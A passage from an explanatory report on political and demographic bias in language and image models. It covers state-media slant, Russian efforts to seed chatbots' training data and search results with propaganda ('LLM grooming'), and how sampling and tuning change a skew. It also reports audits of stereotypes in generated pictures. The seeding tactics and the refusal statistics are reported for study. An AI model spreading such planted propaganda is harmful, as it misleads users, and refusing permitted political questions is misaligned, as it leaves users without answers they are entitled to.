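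Language models judged a larger set of pairs. Osmonbekov reports that the Chinese prompt produced the more favourable answer in 68.8% of pairs for Claude Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus. GPT-4o judged the GPT models and Opus judged the Claude models, so both sometimes graded their own answers. This is less worrying at least for GPT-3.5, where human raters and GPT-4o arrived at similar figures.

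Researchers may write more pointed questions than people usually ask, so Waight and colleagues repeated the comparison with real questions from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and from Chinese question-and-answer sites. They found the same pattern, which also appeared for questions about Russia and North Korea.

### Press freedom in 37 countries

The sixth study tested whether the pattern extends beyond China, using 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their main language. This rule excludes Spanish, for example, whose online text comes from many countries with different media laws. For each country, the researchers compared answers in the local language with answers in English, then examined how the result related to the country's score on the World Press Freedom Index.

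The less free a country's press, the more often the local-language answer was more favourable to those in power. In the countries ranked freest on the index, the answers differed little, and in some cases the local-language answer was slightly less favourable. Waight and colleagues call this result correlational. Countries with little press freedom also differ from freer ones in other ways, including their wealth and how much text exists online in their languages, and these influences are hard to separate with only 37 countries.

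### Other explanations for the language gap

Besides state scripts, censorship could also explain why an answer changes with the language. Censorship removes criticism, so ordinary Chinese web text could make a model more favourable to the government even if it contained no scripted news. The general web text in the Llama experiment did have some effect of this kind. In this explanation, the slant still comes from control of the media, but through what is missing from the corpus.

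Post-training could also affect the answers. Developers probably have fewer example answers in Chinese than in English, so they may correct a pre-training slant less thoroughly in Chinese. A model might also soften its answer to a question in Chinese because the language suggests that the reader lives in China.

Models may also be cautious about local law, and there is some evidence for this. Osmonbekov describes tests in which the Oversight Board, an independent body that Meta set up, gave ten commercial models identical requests for political criticism. On average, the models refused 34% of requests about five countries with restrictive speech laws and 14% of those about five freer countries. The testers were in Australia, where those restrictive laws do not apply. Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning mentioned criminal restrictions or laws against insulting the monarch in nearly all its refusals concerning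 Thailand and Cambodia. That looks more like a learned rule about risk than a favourable opinion of the ruler, though both keep criticism from the user.

Outsiders cannot tell from the audits which of these explanations is right, because they cannot retrain GPT or Claude on different data. The Llama experiment showed that training on state text can produce such a gap, which makes the researchers' explanation plausible. It is not known how much of the gap in commercial models comes from such text.

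### The rerun on newer models

The paper spent almost a year and a half in review, and by the time it appeared, companies had essentially retired the models it tested. The researchers therefore repeated their audits on nine newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. *Model Audit* reports that all nine still answered questions about Chinese leaders and institutions more favourably in Chinese. This time a panel of six language models judged the answers, which reduces the risk that a model favours its own.

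A model can be biased in two languages and still show only a small gap between them. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, gave a more favourable answer about China in Chinese than in English in only 59% of pairs, because its English answers were already strongly favourable. In English, it described China's political system as a "whole-process people's democracy". *Cross-Model Audit* therefore compares different models' answers in the same language. DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most favourable to China in both Chinese and English.

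When the researchers asked GPT-5.5 the questions for 38 countries, its answers in the local language again favoured those in power more often where the media were less free.

The old and new results are hard to compare exactly, partly because the rerun leaves out any question that a model refused in either language, whereas the paper kept refusals in. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 22.5% of the questions in the Chinese-English audit, and Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 23.8%. According to *Cross-National Audit*, DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 33.6% of the questions in the comparison of countries, against 2.5% for GPT-5.5. If models tend to refuse the most sensitive questions, the rerun measures slant only on the less sensitive ones.

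The newer models also completed more state phrases from memory, but the rise in memorisation may be smaller than it looks. Their answers could be up to four times as long, and the researchers now accepted a match anywhere in the answer, so each answer had more chances to contain one.

### Seeding the web on purpose

Waight and colleagues have no evidence that governments have tried to influence language models. China's scripted news had a human audience long before chatbots existed. But the researchers expect governments to try, and many observers think Russia already has.

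The suspicion centres on Pravda, a network of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites. Its sites republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers rather than publishing original articles, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) puts the network's output at 3.6 million articles in 2024. In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, warned that the network seemed to be aimed at chatbots rather than human readers, a tactic it called "LLM grooming".

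Text on such a site can reach a chatbot's answer in two ways. It can enter a training corpus and alter the model's parameters, as the scripted news did to Llama 2. That takes months, and the answer doesn't show where the view came from. The chatbot can also find the page through a live web search. The page is then added to the model's input, and the parameters don't change. An article published in the morning can affect an answer that afternoon, and the answer often links to the source. A citation of a Pravda site is therefore evidence that the chatbot found the page through search, and doesn't show that the site influenced its training.

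Some evidence suggests that Pravda text has reached training data. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by DFRLab, a research group that investigates online influence campaigns, found the network's pages in Common Crawl and signs that language models had absorbed some of them. The network's claims can also reach training data indirectly, through Wikipedia. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) counted 1,907 links to the network on 1,672 Wikipedia pages in 44 languages. A link doesn't copy an article's text into Wikipedia, but an editor who relies on the article may repeat its claims.

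An article's presence in a web crawl does not necessarily mean it will influence a model. OLMo 3's developers discarded most of what they crawled. Removing duplicates is especially likely to exclude articles from a network that republishes other people's text, although translated copies may escape detection. Even if all 3.6 million articles were in English and survived filtering, they would make up about 0.04% of OLMo 3's 9.7 billion web documents. The share could be much higher on an obscure subject that few other sites cover. Finding out whether that is enough to change a model's answers would take an experiment like the one on Llama 2.

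### How often chatbots repeat Russian propaganda

Most of the alarming figures come from tests of finished chatbots, many of which can search the web. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten chatbots in March 2025 on false claims from the Pravda network. In *Talking points*, written for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, Maristany de las Casas (2025) investigated how chatbots surface Russian state media. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on subjects that mainstream news had not covered.

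Two academic audits found much less. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) worked from Britain and Switzerland, repeatedly asking four chatbots 13 questions. In *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, Greene and Shapiro (2026) automated the process, asking five models 6,000 questions and collecting nearly 90,000 answers.

| Audit | Questions | What counted | Share of answers |
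|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard | False claims from the Pravda network | Repeating the claim | 33% |
| Maristany de las Casas | Neutral, biased and manipulative questions | Citing a source linked to the Russian state | 18% |
| GDI | Subjects without mainstream coverage | Repeating a contested or false claim | 70% and 71% |
| Alyukov and colleagues | Known Kremlin disinformation | Supporting the claim | 5% |
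| Greene and Shapiro | Questions drawn from Kremlin propaganda | Agreeing with its narrative | Under 10% |

The choice of questions explains much of the spread. GDI deliberately looked for gaps in news coverage, so its 70% figure applies only within those gaps and doesn't measure how often ordinary users would encounter them. The Insider reports that in the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's tests, 11% of answers to neutral questions cited Russian sources, compared with 24% of answers to openly manipulative ones. Greene and Shapiro found that agreement with propaganda fell further when they asked ordinary questions about Ukraine.

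The audits also count different things. An answer can cite a propaganda site to debunk it. Of the 416 answers that Alyukov and colleagues collected, 34 referred to Pravda sites, but only four of those used the links to support a false claim. The researchers criticise NewsGuard for lumping together claims that chatbots repeated and claims they flagged as disinformation, and for not publishing its full set of questions. But their own audit is small, and about a third of the other 30 answers presented Pravda's version as one side of "conflicting reports", which could easily lead a reader to think the facts are in doubt.

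Alyukov and colleagues attribute the Pravda citations to "data voids", subjects on which reliable sources have published little. Nearly all the citations came in reply to narrow questions that closely matched Pravda stories. The researchers argue that if the network had successfully groomed the models, its influence should also have appeared in answers to broader questions. But propagandists can fill a void on purpose. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) reports that the think tank Demos warned of false material placed on credible-looking sites for chatbots to find when they search. In Demos's study of 3,000 chatbot answers, about one in six supported or reinforced the claims of a sanctioned Russian organisation, and 52% refuted them.

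The covert Pravda network may matter less than open state media. Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026), in *LLM grooming, measured*, collected 18,263 answers from four AI search assistants during Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election. In Russian, 34.6% of answers cited sources owned or influenced by hostile states, compared with 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian. Pravda accounted for only 1% of these citations, and most of the rest were to overt Russian state media and institutions. The citations were most common on well-documented subjects, so data voids cannot explain them. They also did not become more common as the election approached, so the paper attributes them to how the assistants select sources rather than to a coordinated campaign. The answers were generally factual but rarely disclosed that a source was tied to a state.

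Live search can thus produce a language gap much like the one Waight and colleagues trace to training. NewsGuard's *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) also reports a gap for China. In its audit, 11 AI tools repeated pro-China false claims 33% of the time in Mandarin and 24% in English. Lin and Blachez attribute the difference to the sources and systems that chatbots rely on in each language. The audit tested only ten claims, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

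## How training, sampling and product design change a skew

Extra training on scripted news made Llama 2's answers more favourable to China's government, but a skew in the data does not usually reach users at its original size. Software chooses words from a model's probabilities, so the output can differ from the corpus even if the probabilities match it exactly. Post-training changes the probabilities, and hidden instructions, stored memories and search results change the text that the model responds to. Any of these can enlarge, shrink or reverse a skew.

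### Temperature

Suppose a sentence about a new tax continues with "will help" in 60% of the training texts and "will hurt" in 40%, and a model has learned those shares exactly. Plain sampling picks each continuation with its learned probability, so the split stays at 60:40 over many answers.

Developers can change a skew with a setting called temperature. Suppose one view appears in 60% of the training data and another in 40%, and the model gives them matching probabilities. The software raises each probability to the power of 1 divided by the temperature, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities, giving 0.36 and 0.16, which rescale to a split of about 69:31. A temperature of 2 narrows the split to about 55:45. If the software always picks the most likely continuation, the view held in 40% of the data disappears from the output.

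A low temperature favours the most likely wording, which may not express the most common opinion. Suppose 60% of writers support the tax, split equally between "will help", "will work" and "will pay off", while the 40% who oppose it all write "will hurt". At a temperature of 0.5, opposition appears in 57% of answers, and if the software always picks the most likely wording, opposition appears in all of them. A low temperature could also favour scripted state news, because it repeats its phrases word for word.

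Temperature matters less when a model is nearly certain. A 95:5 split becomes 99.7:0.3 at a temperature of 0.5, a change few users would notice. That may be why Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, found no significant change in accuracy when they varied the temperature between 0 and 0.7 on two multiple-choice tests, one about social stereotypes. Temperature may matter more in an essay or a story, where the model has many more choices.

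### Preference tuning

Post-training changes the probabilities themselves. Preference tuning, the stage of the InstructGPT recipe that uses people's rankings, gives each answer a score called a reward. Developers usually add a penalty for moving far from the original model, because training on the reward alone can produce strange text that scores well. The training then maximises the average reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones. A larger β keeps the tuned model closer to the original.

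This problem has an exact solution. The tuned probability of an answer is proportional to its original probability times exp(reward/β), where exp(x) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. If "will help" starts at 60% and "will hurt" at 40%, and the reward for "will help" is higher by β, its weight becomes 0.6 × 2.718, or 1.63, against 0.4. Its share rises to about 80%. A gap of 2β would raise it to 92%.

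Under the same formula, rewards can reverse a skew. If "will hurt" has the higher reward by β, its share rises from 40% to 64%, and a gap of 0.41β makes the two equal. So a fairly mild preference in the rewards can cancel an imbalance learned from billions of documents. Some developers use this deliberately to remove slant, but rewards can also change a skew by accident. If the people ranking answers like a hopeful tone, and hopeful answers more often support the tax, the tuned model's answers will support it more often too. Real training only approximates the formula, and the reward model may not accurately predict what people prefer.

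### Guidance in image models

Image generators have a comparable setting, called the guidance scale. At each step of removing noise, a diffusion model makes one prediction that uses the prompt and another that ignores it. The software then exaggerates the difference between them so that the picture matches the prompt more closely. This roughly amounts to dividing a type of picture's share under the prompt by its general share, raising that ratio to the power of the guidance scale, and multiplying the result by the general share.

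Suppose pictures of people in general show men and women equally often, but 60% of the pictures that fit the prompt "a photo of a nurse" show women. At a guidance scale of 1, the split stays at 60:40. At 2, it becomes 69:31, as it did for text at a temperature of 0.5. At 7.5, a common setting for Stable Diffusion, it would be about 95:5. Actual images won't follow this arithmetic exactly, because guided noise removal only approximates the formula.

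Guidance exaggerates whatever distinguishes a prompt's pictures from pictures in general, so it can increase a minority's share. If men appear in 70% of all pictures but in 60% of those of a particular job, women are more common in pictures of that job than in pictures overall. A guidance scale of 2 would raise women's share from 40% to 51%.

### The bias amplification paradox

Before 2023, researchers had reported that image models amplified the biases in their training data. Seshadri and colleagues investigated because this seemed odd for systems trained to fit that data. They chose 62 occupations, wrote four short prompts for each, such as "A photo of the face of a/an engineer", and generated 500 images per prompt. For each occupation, they measured how far women's share of the generated images was from 50% and subtracted the same distance for the training images. Women made up 25% of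 engineers in the training images and 10% in the generated ones, which are 25 and 40 points from 50%, so the amplification was 15 points.

Stable Diffusion 1.4 seemed to amplify the gender imbalance by an average of 12.57 percentage points across the occupations and prompts, but the training captions and the prompts were not comparable. The prompts never mentioned gender, while 59.5% of the captions did, and caption writers mentioned it more often when it was unexpected. Captions specified gender for 68% of the female mechanics and only 30% of the male ones. Some words also differed in meaning, such as "president", which in captions often meant the head of a company or club, while the model usually drew a national leader.

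Seshadri and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison using captions closer to the prompts. They also used the training captions as prompts.

| Comparison | Average amplification, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| All captions naming the occupation | 12.57 |
| Captions that don't mention gender | 8.66 |
| Captions worded most like the prompts | 6.76 |
| Captions worded most like the prompts that don't mention gender | 4.35 |
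| Training captions used as prompts | 0.68 |

About two thirds of the apparent amplification disappeared when the captions resembled the prompts. The remainder ranged from 1.11 points for the prompt asking for a face to 8.72 for the one asking for a portrait. Guidance could account for some of it, and so could the text encoder, which was trained on separate data that its developers have not released. The averages exclude occupations that skewed towards men in the training images and women in the output, or the reverse, so they don't measure how often the model reversed a skew.

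Later work on models that take no prompt, and so avoid the caption problem, also suggests that amplification is modest. *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models* found only small differences between the training images and the generated ones, and the differences depended partly on the software that labelled the images.

A user who types "engineer" might get nine men for every woman, even though the training data contains a higher share of women than that. Many of the training pictures of women have captions like "female engineer", so the short prompt does not call them up. This mismatch between captions and prompts helps explain the imbalance, but it doesn't make the pictures the user sees any less unequal.

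### Base models and finished models

Comparing a base text model, which has only had pre-training, with the finished version shows most clearly what post-training does. Post-training can leave a slant in place. Ceron and colleagues found that the correlation between a corpus's political positions and a model's was present in most base models and persisted through the later stages.

Post-training can also reverse a skew. *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025) compared base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 and OLMo on political questions. Base versions often fail to answer a bare question with yes or no, so the prompts included example answers. Post-training had a small or moderate effect on most questions, but it reversed the lean on stay-at-home parenting in two sizes of Llama 3.1. An average over all the questions could easily hide such a change.

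Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, argue that a slant for or against particular countries begins in post-training. They tested base and post-trained versions of seven small open models from American, French and Chinese companies. Each scenario described a conflict between two countries. In one, a country shot down a foreign military aircraft that had entered its airspace, and the aircraft's country blamed a navigation error. Bladon and Bent asked each model which country had acted more justifiably and, separately, which had acted less justifiably, then measured the probabilities it gave to answers A and B. They swapped the countries' roles and order, and based their main results on 31 scenarios in which the preferred answer usually changed when the question switched from "more" to "less".

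The results are in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. A score of 0 is neutral, and +1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1 in a country's favour. The base version of Qwen 2.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored −0.15 for China, which is statistically indistinguishable from neutral. The finished version scored +2.91, or odds of about 18 to 1. If preference tuning alone caused this change, the reward gap in the formula above would be about 3β.

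The other models provide weaker evidence. All three Western models moved against China during post-training, and three of the four Chinese models moved towards it. The exception was Yi, from the Chinese company 01.AI, which moved slightly against China. Six of the seven models therefore shifted in the direction their makers' nationality would suggest. This could easily be chance (p = 0.125), although a test that also counts the size of each shift gives p = 0.032. After post-training, only Qwen clearly favoured China.

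Qwen's preference for China does not seem to depend only on facts about real countries. When Bladon and Bent tested the finished Qwen on eight invented country names, it favoured the Chinese-sounding Zhaodong most and the English-sounding Bretherland least. Instructing the model to answer as neutrally as possible reduced its preference for China by about half.

The paper's title overstates its evidence. The example answers and rankings used in post-training are data too, and companies may accidentally make a model more or less favourable to other countries while training it to be helpful or harmless. Bladon and Bent also acknowledge that the base models could have preferences that a multiple-choice test does not reveal. There is a hint of this in their results, where all seven base models were more favourable to China in Chinese than in English, by between 0.06 and 0.81 in log-odds. This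 fits Waight and colleagues' argument that pre-training text contributes to the gap between languages.

The single-letter answers probably exaggerate the skew a user would see, at least for Qwen. When Bladon and Bent let Qwen write a sentence or two of reasoning first, its score fell from +2.91 to +0.84, and its final choices were split almost evenly between China and its opponents. However, the scenarios left out Taiwan, Tiananmen and other subjects on which Chinese models are likely to be most partisan.

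### Assigned personas

After training, a model's slant can change again when someone tells it whom to imitate. Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* by giving seven open models 200,000 invented personas, each a short description of someone's role, background and interests. The models then responded to the 62 statements of the Political Compass Test, which places answers on two axes, economic left to right and libertarian to authoritarian.

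With the personas alone, the answers of the models with 7 or 8 billion parameters covered 14% to 35% of the test's map, and those of the largest models covered up to 49%. The researchers then added explicit political labels. A right-wing authoritarian label moved all seven models in the intended direction. A left-wing libertarian label moved the largest models as intended but moved three of the four smallest to the right on economics.

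A single figure for a model's slant describes its default behaviour, and a larger model may have a wider range around that default. But the personas are a stress test and don't represent real users. The models also had to choose from fixed answers while playing a character. A chatbot may express different politics when it plays a retired soldier than when it answers a retired soldier's question.

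### ChatGPT with its memory on and off

Commercial chatbots can use information about their users. ChatGPT's memory feature, for example, draws on earlier conversations, so a remark about someone's job could affect a later answer about an election. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), a preliminary report from Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), measured this effect in people's own ChatGPT accounts. In the last days before the November 2026 US midterms, the centre recruited 160 ChatGPT users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, which all had competitive Senate races.

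The participants first reported their party, ideology and voting plans, which the researchers did not pass on to ChatGPT. They then installed a browser extension that asked ChatGPT about the Senate candidates' positions, the current administration, local election news and how to vote. In one question, the user named the cost of living as their main concern and asked whom to support in the Texas Senate race. The extension asked each question twice with memory on and twice with it off. The repeats matter because ChatGPT's answers vary even when nothing about the user changes.

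Two AI judges, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, rated every answer from −3, favouring the Democratic side, to +3, favouring the Republican side, without being told whether memory had been on. The judges may lean to one side themselves, but a constant lean would affect the answers with memory on and off equally, so the difference between the two sets is more trustworthy than any single score.

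Turning memory on moved answers towards the user's own party by an average of 0.10 standard deviations. In a separate measure, an answer with memory and one without differed in slant by 0.12 standard deviations more than two answers without memory did. That is about 0.1 points on the seven-point scale, equivalent to one answer in ten moving by one point. Only 2 of the 576 answers to the questions about how to vote contained an outright endorsement. CITP attributes the shift to what the answers emphasised.

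The effect is small, but it could be an underestimate, because ChatGPT often has access to a user's full name and approximate location even with memory off. The evidence that the effect follows the user's party is only moderately strong (p < 0.05). The analysis is still changing. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (Tameez, 2026) quoted an earlier version in which answers with memory were 3% shorter and cited government websites slightly less often. The later version describes no substantial differences in sources or tone.

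### Why audits disagree

Another audit from the same election appears to show a very large slant. *AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026) reports that on 21 October the research team Convovo asked two models to recommend a candidate in 479 US races, three times each, and told them not to hedge. Among answers that named a major-party candidate, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol chose the Democrat 97% of the time and xAI's Grok 4.7 chose the Republican 92% of the time.

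Those percentages leave out refusals and other candidates. GPT refused 313 times in 1,437 attempts and Grok 375 times. GPT chose Democrats in 75% of all answers and Grok chose Republicans in 66%, which is still very lopsided. A forced choice also hides how strong a preference is. If a model gave one party's candidate a 55% probability in every race, software that always took the most likely answer would choose that party every time.

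Small changes in the set-up greatly affected how often the models refused to answer. When Convovo turned off web search and listed the candidates with their parties, Grok refused all three times in 441 of the 479 races, and GPT did so in 43. The ChatGPT and Grok apps refused to answer the original question. Convovo had obtained its recommendations through the companies' application programming interfaces (APIs), which let developers send text to a model from their own software. The Princeton researchers used ordinary ChatGPT accounts and did not insist on an answer, so 97% in one audit is consistent with almost no endorsements in the other.

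APIs are cheaper and easier to test than apps, but an app adds its own hidden instructions, such as how Grok should explain posts on X. Wang and colleagues put identical questions to seven chatbots through both their APIs and their apps. On 200 questions about social stereotypes, GPT 5.4 Thinking scored higher than GPT 5.3 Instant through the API (92.8% against 91.5%) but lower in ChatGPT (90.8% against 93.9%). Adding published versions of the apps' hidden instructions to the API requests did not close the overall accuracy gap between the APIs and the apps. The researchers could not confirm that each API and app used exactly the same model, so some of the gap may come from differences between models.

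Web search adds another source of variation. Miyazaki and Thompson (2026) point out in *Inside AI's election news diet* that a model's training ends well before polling day, so the model has to get current facts about a race from pages it finds online. They traced the searches of five models and found that Grok often read the *New York Times* while Claude relied on Wikipedia. Grok's use of the *Times* makes it unlikely that partisan sources alone explain its Republican choices in Convovo's test, although the two audits used different questions.

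An audit can also go out of date without anyone noticing. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) notes that companies often update models silently, so the same name may refer to different systems a month apart. To account for this, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's LLM Election Observatory repeats a fixed set of questions every few days. It also varies the simulated user's location, party and identity, as Abazorius (2026) explains in *Q&A*. Hsu reports in *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* that the team thought it was too early to draw firm conclusions about systematic bias.

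Some slants have no fixed place on a scale from Democratic to Republican. ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) describes a test of six chatbots by researchers at the University of Waterloo in Canada. One scenario was about whether wind turbines should pause during bird migration, which would reduce their emissions savings by 1%. A chatbot advised against the pause when it was a new proposal, but advised keeping it when it was already policy.

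Across 28,800 answers, the chatbots backed a policy about 70% of the time when it already existed and about 34% of the time when it was new. Differences between chatbots explained only 6.2% of the variation, so the pattern seems to be widespread. It would favour existing policies whether they were left-wing or right-wing, so an audit that averaged over both could report no political slant.

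## Stereotypes in generated pictures and their effect on viewers

If a prompt for a picture of a doctor omits the doctor's sex, age and skin colour, the image generator has to fill them in, whereas a written answer can leave them out. Auditors test for bias in these details by sending the same prompt many times and counting how often each group appears.

### Who appears, and how

Audits from 2023 found strong stereotypes in early versions of Stable Diffusion. *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization* (AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki, 2024) recounts Bianchi et al.'s finding that version 1.4 drew attractive people as white, thugs as Black and terrorists as brown men with beards. Ghosh and Caliskan found that version 2.1 usually drew "a person" as a light-skinned Western man.

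AlDahoul and colleagues then audited a later version, Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), on a larger scale. They generated 10,000 images for each of 32 professions and used software to guess each person's gender and race. Women made up 99% of the nurses, 5% of the doctors and none of the firefighters. White people were the largest group among doctors, lawyers and professors, while 88% of the security guards were Black. When the prompt asked for a terrorist, none of the 10,000 images showed a white person. Faces within some groups also looked much alike, with Middle Eastern faces resembling one another the most and white faces the least.

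Most audits request pictures of people at work, but the same stereotypes appear in pictures of everyday life. *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2025), by Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, covers 2.29 million images that five open models generated from 3,217 prompts about activities, places, objects and jobs. Women made up 88% of the people caring for babies and 83% of those shopping, but only 3% of those mowing lawns and 9% of those playing computer games. Some of these differences exist in real life, though the researchers cite evidence that the typical male gamer is more stereotype than fact. Men also outnumbered women in most places, and women were consistently the majority only in settings connected with education or childcare.

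Some audits also compare how the pictures portray men and women. In *The Digital Mirror*, Leppälampi, Hyrynsalmi and Vanhala (2025) compared about 600 pictures of workers generated in spring 2024. OpenAI's DALL·E 3 drew men 87% of the time, and its rival Ideogram 47%. In both sets, women smiled more than twice as often as men. In Ideogram's pictures, about three quarters of the women and a third of the men were smiling. bidt describes a similar result from Weinmann et al., who analysed 192 portraits of a "competent" person and 192 of a "warm" one. The competent people were mostly men, and the ratio was almost reversed for the warm people.

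All these audits examined still pictures, so their figures may not hold for generated video.

### What has changed in newer systems

Newer versions of a generator are not always fairer. In *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026), Gupta and Brown gave four successive versions of Stable Diffusion the same prompts for 20 jobs and compared the pictures with US labour statistics. On average across the 20 jobs, women make up about half of the workforce. The two middle columns below show by how many percentage points women's share of the pictures fell short of their share of the workforce.

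| Version | Men in pictures | Shortfall of women, all 20 jobs | Shortfall of women, ten traditionally female jobs | White people in pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 77.0% | 27.1 | 41.1 | 56.7% |
| 2.1 | 77.3% | 27.6 | 39.8 | 57.1% |
| XL | 81.0% | 31.2 | 45.9 | 60.7% |
| 3 Medium | 70.1% | 20.4 | 26.0 | 62.0% |

The improvement in version 3 Medium came mainly from ten jobs that women traditionally hold. This version generated mostly women for seven of them, compared with two to four in earlier versions. But 98% of its pilots were men, up from 80–88%, and the share of white people rose slightly with each version.

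These figures are better for comparing versions than for estimating what a user would see. Gupta and Brown found that 60% of SDXL's nurses were women, while AlDahoul and colleagues found 99% with the same model. The two teams used different prompts, image sizes and software for guessing gender, any of which could have contributed to the gap. Auditors' counts also differ from what viewers notice. In *BAFIS*, Klassert, Ulges and Fu (2026) audited five image models and found that standard measures of bias only partly matched people's own ratings.

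Commercial systems have changed more, though not always towards balance. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (Balestri, 2026) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 with prompts for photorealistic pictures of "a human being", "a person", "an individual" and "someone". Gemini produced women 94% of the time, and GPT produced men 71% of the time. GPT's results depended heavily on the wording. "A human being" produced a man in 99% of pictures, but "someone" produced a woman in 73%. The people looked about 27 on average in Gemini's pictures and 32 in GPT's.

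Race was far less varied. Software labelled 96% of the people in Gemini's pictures and 97% of those in GPT's as white, and it labelled none of Gemini's 1,600 people as Black. The "white" label may be too broad, because many of Gemini's faces had medium skin tones, although Balestri attributes part of that to make-up. AlDahoul and colleagues, using different software, classified 47% of SDXL's pictures of "a person" as white. The surplus of men has shrunk in some newer systems and reversed in Gemini, but these audits show no decline in the surplus of white people. Balestri used the companies' APIs, and an app that rewrites prompts to add diversity could produce a different mix.

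### Generated faces and real ones

Generated people also tend to be better looking than real ones, even when nobody asks for beauty. In *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, Alvero, Dennison and colleagues (2026) tested 27 image generators released between 2022 and 2026. Their main prompts combined one of 14 racial, ethnic or national groups with a sex and one of eight jobs, as in "Nigerian female doctor", and asked for a full face looking at the camera. Other prompts left out one of the three details. None of the prompts mentioned looks. The researchers collected 51,300 generated faces and compared them with 89,435 photographs of real people.

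The researchers scored every face with three programs that predict how people would rate its attractiveness. The first was trained on ratings by people in China, the second on a multi-ethnic set of faces, and the third on labels attached to celebrity photographs. They treated the third as a secondary check because it was not built specifically to rate attractiveness. Faces from 24 of the 27 generators scored significantly higher than the comparison photographs under both main programs. The average gap was 1.23 standard deviations with the first program, 0.94 with the second and 0.43 with the third.

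The gap in attractiveness between generated and real faces depends greatly on which real faces the researchers use for comparison, so no single figure describes it. Almost four fifths of the real photographs came from a single collection. The gap was 1.98 standard deviations with the first program and 1.08 with the second when the generated faces were compared with a set of standardised portraits from Chicago. It was close to zero with both programs when they were compared with the photographs used to train the second. The generated faces are therefore more attractive than those in many collections of real faces.

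Alvero and colleagues also asked 550 US adults to rate the attractiveness of 1,374 of the faces from 1 to 7. The raters saw only an oval crop of each face, so hair, clothes and background could not affect the ratings. Photographs averaged 3.10, and faces from each of the 23 generators with enough rated pictures averaged higher, by 0.34 points (Stable Diffusion 3) to 2.06 points (GPT Image 1.5). This held for pictures of both men and women and within all six broad racial and ethnic groups. *Recognition of real and artificial intelligence-generated faces* likewise reports that people found generated faces more attractive, but mentions an earlier study of computer-generated faces that found the opposite, possibly because those faces looked less realistic.

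The programs' scores and the human ratings lead to different conclusions about whether newer systems have less of this bias. Midjourney's gap fell from 0.88 standard deviations in version 6 to 0.36 in version 8 in the programs' scores, but grew from 0.97 points to 1.62 in the human ratings. Between OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 and GPT Image 2, the gap nearly halved in the programs' scores but fell only from 2.06 points to 1.81 in the human ratings. The programs were trained on real photographs and may not detect what makes the newest generated faces appealing. The human ratings are better evidence of what people find attractive, and they do not show a general decline in the bias.

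Professional fashion models, a more demanding comparison group, scored higher on average than the generated faces. Still, 23% of the generated faces, and 37% of those from prompts for women, outscored the median fashion model. This comparison uses only the programs' scores.

Alvero and colleagues cannot say which part of development causes the gap. Training on pictures that people have rated as attractive is one plausible cause, and the LAION filter that Taylor and colleagues studied selected pictures by a similar criterion.

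### Lower scores for groups with darker skin

Averaged over all the generators and programs, faces from prompts for white people scored highest for attractiveness. Faces from prompts for Ethiopian, Black and Nigerian people ranked in the bottom three under all three programs, with Nigerian faces last each time. Under both main programs, white faces outscored Black and Nigerian ones for every generator.

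The programs' rankings differed much more at the top of the list. One ranked white faces first and another ranked Korean faces first. The programs also differed in whether they rated men or women as more attractive. More specific labels changed the scores too. Nigerian faces scored below Black ones, Mexican faces below Hispanic or Latino ones, and Indian faces below South Asian ones.

The programs themselves might prefer white faces, so Alvero and colleagues also ran them on photographs of real people. The table gives the average score of white faces minus that of Black faces. Each program has its own scale, so the numbers are comparable only within a row. The last column shows how much of the gap among generated faces remained after the researchers adjusted for apparent age, skin lightness, facial fat, blur and 38 other features, such as make-up and facial hair.

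| Program | Gap in real photographs | Gap in generated faces | Gap remaining after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on ratings from China | 0.23 | 0.61 | 77% |
| Trained on multi-ethnic faces | 0.38 | 0.74 | 99% |
| Trained on celebrity photographs | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0% |

All three programs gave white people higher scores in real photographs, but the gap was about two to six times as large among generated faces. The researchers also compared each group's generated faces with photographs of the same group, which cancels out any fixed bonus that a program gives to white faces. The increase in score from photographs to generated faces was still larger for white faces than for Black faces, by roughly half to three quarters of a standard deviation.

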